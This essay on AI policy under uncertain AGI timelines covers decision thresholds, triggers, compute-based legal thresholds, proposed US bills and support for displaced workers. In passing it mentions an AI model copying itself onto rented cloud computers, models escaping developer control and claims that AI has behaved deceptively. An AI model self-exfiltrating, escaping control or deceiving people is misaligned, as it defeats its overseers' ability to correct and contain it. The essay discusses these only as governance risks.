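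The best evidence for this approach comes from water planning. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes how RAND tested a Southern California water agency's 25-year plan in 200 possible futures. In nearly 120 of them, costs were at least 20% above the agency's best estimate. RAND then modeled the same plan with a check every five years and corrective action whenever the gap between projected supply and demand passed a preset size. The number of expensive futures fell to about 30. Adding some early investment in recycling and storage reduced it to 25, and the agency chose that version. Nearly all of the improvement came from monitoring and adjusting the plan rather than from early spending. But a water shortage develops over years, and an agency can correct it afterwards, which may not be true of a dangerous AI system.

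*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) makes the best case for general resilience. It points out that pandemic influenza topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations worked badly against COVID-19 because they didn't allow for people who spread a virus without symptoms. The paper instead recommends asking what a government must be able to do in many different crises. For example, planners don't need to know how likely an AI model is to copy itself onto rented cloud computers to ask who would notice, which agency would take charge, and whether that agency could legally order the cloud company to shut the machines down.

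In a pilot, Mengesha and colleagues rated 13 government capabilities and ranked them under five decision rules, from "useful in any future" to "insurance against the worst case." Most rules gave nearly the same order, with mobilizing institutions and acting jointly with other countries near the top. If a larger study confirms this, a government could start work before settling how much risk it will accept. One rule, which counted only capabilities that would decide the outcome of a crisis, gave a different order. Mobilizing institutions met that standard in 4% of scenarios, while containing a deployed AI system met it in 32%, the highest share. So general preparedness may help in many crises without being enough to stop them.

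The case for holding back starts from a dilemma that the technology scholar David Collingridge described in 1980. Early on, nobody knows enough about a new technology's harms to justify controlling it, and by the time the harms are apparent, control has become "costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). The first half of the dilemma is just as much a reason to wait, although people often cite the dilemma as a reason to act early. Designers who commit early may aim at the wrong target. Danzig gives the example of systems that detect biological attacks by looking for a short list of known germs, although biotechnology now lets attackers alter germs or make new ones.

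Early rules also have drawbacks that are easy to miss. Sarma and colleagues list compliance work that only big companies can afford, barriers to open-source development, and research that people never start, which nobody can count. Collingridge advised keeping several options open and preferring decisions that are quick to correct and have low fixed costs.

Some supporters of "evidence-based" AI policy would specify in advance which capabilities or harms should lead to which responses. An article on the news site Transformer notes that this closely resembles if-then commitments. Waiting for evidence in this way amounts to preparing in stages, and the remaining disagreement is about how much evidence should trigger each stage.

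### A threshold instead of a date

The four rules conflict less when planners apply them to one measure at a time. Suppose a measure costs 1 and averts a loss of 20 if AGI comes before the measure could otherwise be ready. The measure is worth taking if the chance of that is above 1/20, or 5%, because the expected loss it averts is then greater than its cost. If it cost 8 instead, the chance would have to be above 8/20, or 40%.

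Say the relevant period runs to the end of 2031. The table ignores differences in how the forecasters define AGI.

| Forecast | Chance by end of 2031 | Take the measure costing 1? | Take the measure costing 8? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LEAP experts, if their 20% chance by 2039 builds up evenly | About 8% | Yes | No |
| Erdil, full automation | About 29% | Yes | No |
| Metaculus | Over 50% | Yes | Yes |

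The highest estimate is more than six times the lowest, but the cheap measure is justified under all three forecasts, so a minister can approve it without deciding which forecast is right. The disagreement does matter for the expensive measure, so further work on the forecast could be worth paying for.

Real measures need a slightly longer formula, because some would be useful anyway and few would avert the whole loss:

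threshold = (C − B) / (e × L)

C is the full cost of the measure, including any harm from a badly designed rule. B is the benefit the measure brings even if AGI never comes, L is the loss, and e is the share of the loss that the measure would prevent.

People who want to prepare now usually think that L is very large. General resilience means looking for measures where B is at least as big as C, so the threshold is zero and no forecast is needed. People who would hold back think that C is higher and e lower than planners assume. They may be right even about the cheap measure. If it averts only half the loss, its threshold rises to 10%, which the LEAP estimate no longer meets. A trigger keeps the threshold the same and delays action until new evidence raises p above it.

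Planners used this kind of reasoning in 2007, when Congress was debating whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance. The Treasury and the Congressional Budget Office calculated that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money, assuming that Congress would pay nothing to uninsured owners after a large attack. RAND instead tested thousands of combinations of 17 assumptions. The two that mattered most were the chance of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses and the share of uninsured losses that Congress would cover. The guarantee saved money across a very wide range of both, so people who disagreed about terrorism could still vote the same way. Congress renewed it, and RAND says its analysis contributed significantly to the debate.

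RAND recommends its method, robust decision making, for cases where people cannot agree on probabilities. In *Tough enough?*, Mogensen and Thorstad (2020) ask whether the method relies on unstated probabilities. Counting the futures in which a plan fails, for instance, seems to treat every future as equally likely. The choice of scenarios can then act as an implicit forecast. Mengesha and colleagues note that 12 of 15 American planning scenarios for homeland security were about terrorism, which skewed the list of capabilities the government thought it needed. Their own AI scenarios fit Britain's Take-Off future better than its Slow Burn future. So general resilience depends on forecasts somewhat more than its supporters suggest, whereas with an explicit threshold critics at least have a number to dispute.

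### When waiting is safe

A trigger helps only if it leaves enough time to act. Lead time is how long a measure takes to put in place, including the time officials need to agree that the trigger has been met. Warning time is the time between the first clear evidence that a capability is coming and its arrival. Waiting for the trigger is safe when warning time is longer than lead time.

Deciding how to respond to a threat can take up all the warning time. Danzig describes the Pentagon's delay in buying armored vehicles that could withstand roadside bombs in Iraq. All the main kinds of bomb were apparent by 2004 or 2005, and the bombs caused 50% to 80% of American deaths there from mid-2005 to early 2008. The Pentagon did not act on the request for the vehicles until late 2007. Opponents had real objections, including that the tall vehicles tipped over more easily, and military leaders hoped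 that wars of this kind would be short. Resolving those objections took more than two years.

METR's time horizons can be used to estimate roughly how much warning a trigger would give for AI. Suppose a government is worried about AI that can complete year-long projects (2,000 working hours) 80% of the time. The amount of warning depends on how many times the 80% time horizon must still double after the trigger is met, and how fast it doubles.

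| Trigger: AI's 80% time horizon reaches | Warning if it doubles every 4 months | Warning if it doubles every 7 months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 hours | 36 months | 63 months |
| 1 working week (40 hours) | 23 months | 40 months |
| 2 working weeks (80 hours) | 19 months | 33 months |
| 3 working months (500 hours) | 8 months | 14 months |

A government can safely wait until AI manages two-week projects before starting a measure that takes one year, but not one that takes three. On the faster trend, the three-year measure should have started when AI reached a time horizon of four hours, which Claude Mythos Preview did in April 2026. A government that started it this December would finish about eight months too late.

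The actual warning could be even shorter, because METR's tests no longer give reliable figures for the best models and companies may have stronger models that outsiders haven't seen. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) adds that an intelligence explosion would leave institutions much less time to adapt. Official procedures can also reduce warning time. According to Mengesha and colleagues, Britain's National Security Risk Assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away. If a measure takes three years and work starts only when the risk appears in that assessment, it will be finished at least a year late.

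Danzig recommends making decisions faster instead of trying to predict further ahead. A government can draft an emergency law, train the staff and agree who is in charge before it needs any of them. If that cut a measure's lead time from three years to one, officials could set its trigger on the faster trend at 250-hour tasks instead of four-hour ones, which would give them two more years of evidence before committing. Danzig also recommends leaving some choices, such as the software in a weapons system, until late in a project. In AI policy, that could mean building an evaluation center now and choosing its tests each year.

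Waiting can be the right choice even when it risks being late. If a country delays the measure that costs 8 by a year, and AGI has a 4% chance of arriving while the country is unprotected, the expected loss from the delay is 4% of 20, or 0.8. If there is more than a 10% chance that the year's evidence will show the measure to be useless, waiting saves more than 0.8 on average. This is the best argument for waiting, and it is strongest when a measure is expensive and researchers are learning fast.

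### Designing a trigger

The water agency could measure its own supply and demand, check them on a fixed schedule, and decide in advance how to respond. Governments that want to set triggers for AI would find this harder because companies hold most of the data and there are no agreed measurements.

A useful trigger is closely tied to the harm it is meant to prevent. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, proposes six capabilities that might deserve preparation and commitments in advance. One example he has used, quoted by Transformer, is a model that could stand in for an expert adviser on producing chemical or biological weapons. That capability is a much better sign of danger than a score on a general test, but experts must judge whether a model has it, and they may disagree.

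Even triggers that look precise can be ambiguous. Sarma and colleagues suggest revising plans that assume a long wait once AI can complete multiweek software projects by itself, or once it has substantially automated more than half of AI research. AI has already done months' worth of work on large software projects, but only where the work was easy to check. By August Claude led about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research, but leading work isn't the same as automating it. One could argue that the first trigger has been met and the second is close, or dispute both claims.

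Sarma and colleagues warn against triggers that automatically set off a policy, and would instead use indicators to structure regular reviews. AI has already passed professional exams and beaten tests that were supposed to stay hard for years, but no single milestone changed policy dramatically. By contrast, the LessWrong post *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* argues that companies should act as if they had committed in 2020 to pause AI development if AI behaved deceptively, which it says AI has now done or nearly done. The argument is weak because anyone inventing a 2020 trigger today can pick one that has since been met, but it does show why triggers should be written down and dated.

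Officials can hold a review and still do nothing. Mengesha and colleagues note that disputes over whether a threshold has been crossed can block action, as they have in climate negotiations, and that outsiders can't reliably check whether a company has crossed its own threshold. As a compromise, the trigger could start a review with a deadline and a named person who must decide, and a modest safeguard could take effect if that person misses it. The government would keep its discretion, but delay would no longer be the easiest option.

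### Which measures to take now

The threshold and the two kinds of time are a fairly good way to sort common proposals. The entries below are judgments, because nobody has published comparable costs for all the proposals.

| Measure | Useful without AGI? | Lead time | When to act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Government capacity to evaluate AI | Yes | Long, mainly because of hiring | Now |
| Emergency plans and exercises | Partly | Short | Now |
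| Costly security rules for AI companies | Partly | Varies | When tests show a dangerous capability, before release |
| Systems for supporting displaced workers | Yes | Years | Now |
| Extra payments to those workers | No | Short, if the systems exist | When job losses appear |
| Tracking advanced AI chips | Partly | Long, if other countries must agree | Now, if the cost is low |
| A ban on large training runs | No | Long | Only on strong evidence |

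Evaluation capacity is the easiest choice because it helps with today's AI and gives more warning for everything else in the table. Sarma and colleagues count it among the investments that make sense whether AGI comes in 2030 or 2050. They stress that evaluators need trusted access to models before release.

For security measures, they advise assuming the shorter of the plausible timelines. Some of these measures also have benefits outside AI. Better medical countermeasures, for example, would help against a natural outbreak. But partial preparation may achieve very little against loss of control. In Mengesha and colleagues' pilot, some loss-of-control scenarios required as many as 12 of the 13 capabilities, so lacking any one of those could ruin the response. Biological scenarios required few, so a government with a small budget would do more good at first by spending it on biological threats.

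Governments need to decide separately when to start paying displaced workers and when to start preparing other support. Payments can wait for actual job losses. AI capability would be a poor trigger for them, since equally capable AI can lead to very different levels of unemployment, as in the British scenarios. But Sarma and colleagues point out that retraining programs, portable benefits and room in the budget take years of legislative and administrative work, so a government that waits for job losses before starting on them will have no way to respond.

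Limits on training are the hardest case. Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI before they have clear evidence that they should. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialized chips, but running it afterwards takes only a few. Once a dangerous model exists, a country can hardly prove to its rivals that it has deleted every copy. Restraint therefore works best before anyone trains such a model.

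Better training methods also make limits harder to enforce. According to the estimates Barnett cites, the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If training a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips today, a training run of the same length would need only 100 after about six years at the slow rate, or about 20 months at the fast one. An inspector could easily miss 100 chips. Barnett considers this kind of progress almost impossible to reverse, whereas a government that refuses inspections today could still change its mind. This is the second half of Collingridge's dilemma. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, adds that by then people with an interest in the technology's survival will resist controls.

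Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for warning about extinction, says governments can keep the option of restraint at relatively small cost. That is plausible for tracking new chips, because only a few factories make them, but much less so for the full plan, which would also restrict research that makes AI more capable and require rival powers to inspect each other's data centers. Tracking chips resembles the measure that costs 1. A ban on large training runs probably costs more than 8, because C would then include the medicines and economic growth that people would give up. Forecasters who disagree about AGI could reasonably agree to track chips while disagreeing about a ban.

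### Objections to planning for AGI

Some critics think that forecasting AGI and planning around the forecasts serves AI companies. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) argues that changes in predicted AGI dates often reflect funding cycles and competition, and that talk of imminent AGI is used to demand fast investment and light regulation. Company leaders do benefit from such talk, but funding can't explain every early date. The paper itself mentions that in 2011, before most of the money arrived, DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2028.

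The threshold test gives a partial answer, because a skeptic can use the lowest forecast available and see which measures still pass. Independent evaluation passes, and companies gain little from it. Subsidized data centers deserve more suspicion. Collingridge described a "hedging circle" in energy policy, in which planners built power stations to meet a high forecast of demand, and consumers then used more energy because it was available. A government that builds data centers because it expects AGI could create demand in the same way, then take that demand as proof that the forecast was right. Rules can also benefit the largest companies if smaller ones can't afford to comply.

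A second objection is that planning for AGI draws attention from harms that AI already causes. Officials' time is limited, so C should include the present harm they could otherwise have prevented. Suppose the team that would carry out the measure costing 1 could instead prevent 3 units' worth of present harm, such as fraud. C is then 4, and the threshold rises from 5% to 20%, above the LEAP estimate of 8%. That is a good reason to favor measures that address both present harms and AGI, such as incident reporting and better testing. It doesn't justify ignoring AGI, because some of the cheapest preparations, such as deciding which agency would take charge in an emergency, take up very little of officials' time.

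The last objection is that a large enough imagined loss can justify anything. Sarma and colleagues accept that the argument from unequal costs has this flaw when people take it to extremes. If L is 20,000 instead of 20, a measure that costs 1 passes at a probability of 0.005%. Current forecasts of AGI are far higher than that, but this isn't enough to answer the objection, because AGI must also lead to the loss and the measure must prevent it. With an 8% chance of AGI, a 10% chance that it leads to catastrophe and a 1% chance that the measure prevents the catastrophe, the combined probability is 0.008%, or one in 12,500.

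So the objection holds against some measures even if AGI is likely. A sensible safeguard is to check whether a measure would still pass if L were a loss the country has experienced, such as the cost of a pandemic or a financial crisis. Evaluation capacity and emergency plans should pass easily. A measure that passes only when L includes the end of humanity needs much better evidence that it would work.

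## Writing laws for abilities that may come early, late or never

Many of the costlier measures, such as limits on training, need a law, and laws usually take years. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and it came into force in August 2024. Its duties for high-risk AI, such as systems that screen job applicants, were due to apply from August 2026. That July, the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Even the earlier date is more than six and a half years after the proposal. ChatGPT came out while lawmakers were still working on the act, and they had to add rules for general-purpose models.

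A law proposed in January 2027 that took just as long would apply from about August 2033. Metaculus forecasters think AGI will probably exist by then. Erdil's figures imply about a one-in-three chance of full automation by that date, and the LEAP experts' figures imply about a 10% chance of AGI.

Treaties can take even longer. Governments discussed autonomous weapons at the UN for 13 years before agreeing, on 21 November 2026, to start developing international rules. Experts have two years to write a text, and governments haven't decided whether it will be binding, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026). If talks on AGI began now and went at the same pace, drafting would start around the end of 2039.

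Lawmakers sometimes move faster than Amodei suggests in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, where he compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. The amendment that postponed the EU's high-risk duties and banned AI apps that make fake nude images took only about eight months. In the US, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a discussion draft in June 2026 and introduced the FRONTIER Act, the main AI safety bill now before Congress, in July. But if the president signed it in mid-2027, regulators would have until about the end of that year to write the detailed rules, which is around when forecasters at the AI Futures Project expect AI to match top experts.

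### Thresholds based on computing power

A law can avoid naming a date by covering any model trained with more than a set amount of computing. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, sets the threshold at 10²⁶. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, uses the same figure and counts fine-tuning as well as the original training run.

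A common approximation for the size of a training run is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, had 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens (word fragments). Training it therefore took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the EU's threshold but below California's.

A developer can do this calculation before training starts, which is a big advantage, but training methods keep improving. If a model takes 10²⁶ operations to train today, the estimates Barnett cites imply that seven months to about two years from now, an equally capable one will take only 10²⁵. California's law would not cover the new model, even though it could do just as much harm. Meanwhile, as budgets grow, a growing number of ordinary models exceed the threshold.

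Legislators have tried to solve this by creating ways to revise the threshold. The European Commission can change the EU's threshold itself, but the European Parliament and national governments then have three months to object, or six if they ask for more time. In California, a state department must review the law's definitions every year from January 2027, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature. Sarma and colleagues warn that annual assessments will be too slow if transformative abilities appear in the late 2020s. If AI's time horizon doubles every four months, it grows eightfold between annual reviews.

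### Thresholds based on ability

A law can instead cover models that have a certain ability, which is closer to what legislators worry about. The AI Act also does this, using its number of operations only as a shortcut for identifying models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. The Commission can add a model that falls below the number, and a developer can argue that a model above it should be exempt. A definition tied to the most advanced models doesn't go out of date, but a model could drop out of the category when better ones appear, even if it is as dangerous as before.

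Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a bill that uses a fixed standard and would permanently ban "superintelligence." According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), their summary covers systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities" and systems able to dominate humans. The first category is closer to most definitions of AGI than to superintelligence. Chen's group, which argues that today's language models are already generally intelligent, might say that companies are already selling products the bill would ban, while someone using LEAP's definition would say they aren't. A company facing a permanent ban needs to know which reading a court would adopt.

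Ability is also hard to measure before a model exists, so this kind of threshold works better for stopping a release than a training run. Companies' proposals have not solved this problem. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes a framework OpenAI published in June because it specifies in far more detail how federal law would override state law than how anyone would define or measure the thresholds.

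### Expiry dates, delegated powers and emergency brakes

A sunset clause makes a law expire on a set date unless legislators renew it. In 2025, House Republicans passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation as part of a budget bill. Amodei objected that AI could fundamentally change the world within two years, and that "in 10 years, all bets are off" (Quartz, *Anthropic's CEO has a problem with the GOP's push*). The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. The June 2026 discussion draft would also have overridden state laws on developing AI models, but only for three years (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*).

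The value of a sunset clause depends on what happens when the law lapses. If the override of state laws lapses, the states get their powers back, even if Congress is deadlocked. But if Congress is deadlocked when a safety requirement lapses, companies are left with no requirement at all, possibly just when it is most needed. It might be better for safety requirements to continue until Congress changes them. Three years is also a long time in this field, since AI's time horizon would grow about 500-fold if it doubled every four months.

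Legislators can also delegate the details to an agency, which can usually change a rule faster than Congress can pass a law. The FRONTIER Act would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), this official would have 180 days to set rules for licensing outside evaluators and minimum requirements for companies' safety plans.

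One risk of delegation is that the agency becomes a bottleneck. The commentary *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, by Amuse on X, argues that if only a few evaluators get licenses, the wait for an appointment could work like a ban. To guard against this, the bill would have a government watchdog check every year for a shortage of evaluators. It would also require licensed evaluators only for companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in recent AI spending, so small developers wouldn't have to wait.

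Emergency powers are for dangers that nobody foresaw in time. Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk." The bill defines this as "a present or impending catastrophic risk," which doesn't specify how near or how likely the catastrophe must be. Carrying out an emergency order also requires a way to turn the system off. A separate bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would make companies maintain one.

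The US government has already stopped access to AI models without any of these bills. Anthropic halted access to two models on 12 June 2026 because of export controls and restored it on 1 July after the government lifted the restrictions, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* An existing power can therefore work very quickly. But Congress wrote export law to control what other countries can obtain, so it is a poor guide to whether a model is safe to use in the United States.

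### How OpenAI and Microsoft gave up on defining AGI

The longest-running attempt to tie binding terms to AGI was a contract between Microsoft and OpenAI. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, the companies agreed that Microsoft's commercial rights would cover only technology from before AGI, so both needed to know what would count as AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the terms through their public versions and press reports.

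| Date | How the companies would identify AGI | What depended on it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July 2019 | OpenAI's charter: AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | Microsoft's commercial rights to new technology |
| 2023 | AI able to generate the maximum profits owed to early investors, about $100 billion | Microsoft's commercial rights to new technology |
| October 2025 | OpenAI declares it and an independent expert panel verifies it | Microsoft's exclusive rights, and its access to research methods until 2030 at the latest |
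| February 2026 | No change | No change |
| April 2026 | No test | Nothing |

The charter's definition was far too vague for a contract worth billions. The profit test, which the public learned of only in December 2024, was more precise but measured the wrong thing. A company could earn $100 billion from mediocre AI with good advertising, and a system that outperformed every human expert would earn nothing if its developer kept it secret. The test was also open to dispute because it depended on what the systems were able to earn, not what they had earned.

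The expert panel replaced the definition with a procedure. That is sensible when a definition has failed, and courts handle vague words like "reasonable" in much the same way. But the panel would still have needed some standard and could have taken months to agree. Billions of dollars would have depended on its answer, so the losing company would have had a strong reason to dispute it.

In April 2026 the companies switched to terms based on dates and sums of money. Microsoft's license to OpenAI's models and products now runs through 2032 and is no longer exclusive. OpenAI will share revenue with Microsoft through 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI's announcement didn't mention AGI, but Willison took that phrase to mean the AGI clause had ended, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* says outright that it has.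 OpenAI therefore owed Microsoft the same amount after Greg Brockman said in September that one could already speak of AGI with GPT-6 Astra. Under the October 2025 terms, a formal declaration of AGI would have gone to the panel.

Two companies with excellent lawyers spent almost seven years on the problem of defining AGI and then removed it from their contract. Legislators would find it harder, because parties to a contract can renegotiate whenever both agree, while a statute binds companies that never accepted its wording and may carry criminal penalties. But few of the laws now under discussion need the word AGI. For example, a rule about AI that can help make a biological weapon works the same way whether or not anyone calls the system general.

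### Who must show that a model is dangerous

Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that federal AI legislation has largely stalled, but that Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation, so a bill might still need enough Republican votes to override a veto.

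Two of the proposals they will inherit come from Anthropic. In October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. On 30 November, Amodei (2026) outlined a much stricter law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

| | FRONTIER Act (July) | Leaked Anthropic bill (October) | Amodei's outline (November) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who checks models | Evaluators with a government license | Evaluators who register but need no license | Agencies or licensed evaluators, plus evaluators inside each company |
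| Who can block one | The commerce secretary | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks | The government, through a set procedure |
| What they must show | A "present or impending" catastrophic risk | A foreseeable, imminent risk of specified harms | An "unacceptable risk to the public" |
| Can an agency tighten the rules? | Yes | Hardly | It could lengthen the waiting period |
| State safety laws | Overrides some | Overrides some, and limits states' power to suspend models | States mostly free to go further |

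The leaked bill sets a high bar. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the risk must involve more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury for more than 50 people, and must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. An evaluator who finds such a risk has 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department, which must then persuade a judge.

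The word "imminent" causes more difficulty than the size of the harm. If evaluators think a model has a 2% chance of helping someone release a pathogen in the next three years that would kill a million people, the expected toll is 20,000 deaths. But a judge could reasonably decide that a small chance spread over three years isn't imminent. An almost certain cyberattack next week that would do $1.1 billion of damage would qualify. Requiring imminence suits dangers that people can see coming, but it works badly for abilities whose consequences may come early, late or never.

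The bill also puts the burden of proof on the government, although the developer has most of the evidence. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, points out that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the Commerce Department or the evaluators. It would have to consider how blocking the model would hurt the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the bill doesn't tell the court to consider the harm of not blocking it. Judges would probably consider that anyway, since that harm is the government's reason for requesting a block, but the wording still favors the developer.

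Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI criticizes the lack of licensing. Companies choose and pay their evaluators, so he expects evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least troublesome audits. He also gave the best defense of the bill, in comments quoted in Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. He argued that a president could most easily abuse the powers of emergency shutdown and broad rulemaking against a disfavored company, so even someone who takes safety seriously might want to limit them. The export controls in June made this a concrete worry for Anthropic. But a court could guard against abuse by reviewing an order soon after it took effect, which would be much safer than requiring the government to win its case before the order could take effect.

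Anthropic has promised to rewrite the parts on state law. Its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, also described the aim of the blocking power differently from the draft, saying that a court should be able to block a model with dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards (quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). That would be a better test than imminence, because evaluators can examine a model's capabilities and safeguards today without predicting when anyone will misuse it.

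Amodei's November outline is closer to Cimino's version. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using one internally, so the evidence would exist before release. The government could block training and internal use as well as release. Companies would also have to meet safety thresholds before building more capable models, which would shift part of the burden of proof to them.

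The main objection is that nobody knows how to do these assessments well. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that scientists can't reliably determine what dangers a model might pose in future, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). They fear that companies would continue as before but with official approval. Mowshowitz adds, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that a company that wanted to game its risk reports could probably do so. These are good reasons not to treat approval as proof of safety, but weaker reasons to oppose the blocking power itself. Lifland (2026) expects contested judgments but still supports that power in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, because the alternative is to trust the companies.

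Critics from industry distrust the regulator. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports a complaint from Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI and none on aligning the officials who could shut it down. Le Pogam also thinks the rules would protect companies that can afford many lawyers. Bullock agrees with much of the outline but questions Anthropic's sincerity, because the only federal bill its lobbyists have promoted is the weak one from October.

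### A waiting period between models

The most original part of Amodei's outline is a "speed limit." A company that developed a significantly more capable model could not use it to improve future models for perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. This rule works well when nobody knows when AGI will arrive, because each new model triggers it and lawmakers would not need to forecast or define AGI.

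A 90-day wait would also slow progress most when progress was fastest. Suppose each new model does all the work of building the next, and that work stops during the wait.

| Time to build the next model | With a 90-day wait | Speed compared with no wait |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 months | 15 months | 80% |
| 3 months | 6 months | 50% |
| 1 month | 4 months | 25% |

In practice the effect would be smaller, because staff and older models could keep working during the wait. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days for every improvement, starting in January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that could do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. Anthropic's voluntary wait is only 14 days. If the company keeps to it throughout, Lifland expects it to delay the first milestone by about two weeks and the second by about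 four. All these figures are very uncertain.

Andrew Yoon of the AI safety nonprofit CivAI calls the proposed waits too short and says that nothing in the outline would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. Lifland would also like a longer wait. The AI Futures Project thinks that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slower development, which would require an agreement with China.

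Competition with China is also the main argument against a longer wait. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. A delay of three and a half to five months would use up about 30% to 80% of that lead, unless Chinese developers slowed down too. They might slow down somewhat, since they learn from American models, but relying on that would be risky.

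If the wait applies only to a model with "significantly greater" capabilities, a company could avoid it by releasing a series of small improvements. The law could prevent this by comparing each new model with the last one that completed a wait, rather than with the most recent one. Regulators would also have to decide which uses count as improving future models. Anthropic exempts safety work from its own wait, but better methods for controlling a model often also make it more useful.

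### Responding to job losses without a forecast

Benefit and tax systems avoid most of these problems because they can respond to what has already happened. In June, Anthropic proposed wage insurance, capital accounts, tax incentives and a wider safety net, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). When someone loses a job and takes a lower-paid one, wage insurance pays part of the difference in pay. If it covered half, a worker who went from $80,000 to $50,000 would get $15,000 a year. The law shouldn't require workers to prove that they lost their jobs because of AI, since often nobody will know whether they did.

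The US Extended Benefits program already has an automatic trigger. It generally pays up to 13 more weeks of unemployment benefits in a state where at least 5% of insured workers are claiming benefits and that rate is at least 120% of its average for the same period in the previous two years. The comparison with earlier years works for recessions but would fail if AI caused lasting unemployment. Suppose the rate goes from 4% to 8% and stays there. At first it is 200% of the earlier average. A year later it is 133%, and after two years it is 100%, so the extra weeks stop even though unemployment is as high as before. Lawmakers could fix this now by dropping the comparison when the rate is very high.

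Taxes could adjust in a similar way. If a government takes 30% of wages and 20% of profits, it loses $10 billion for every $100 billion of income that moves from workers to owners, just as more people need help. A law could raise the tax on profits automatically once wages' share of national income had stayed below a set level for a year or two. Statisticians often revise that share long afterwards, so the law would also need a rule for taxes already collected when a revision puts the share above that level.
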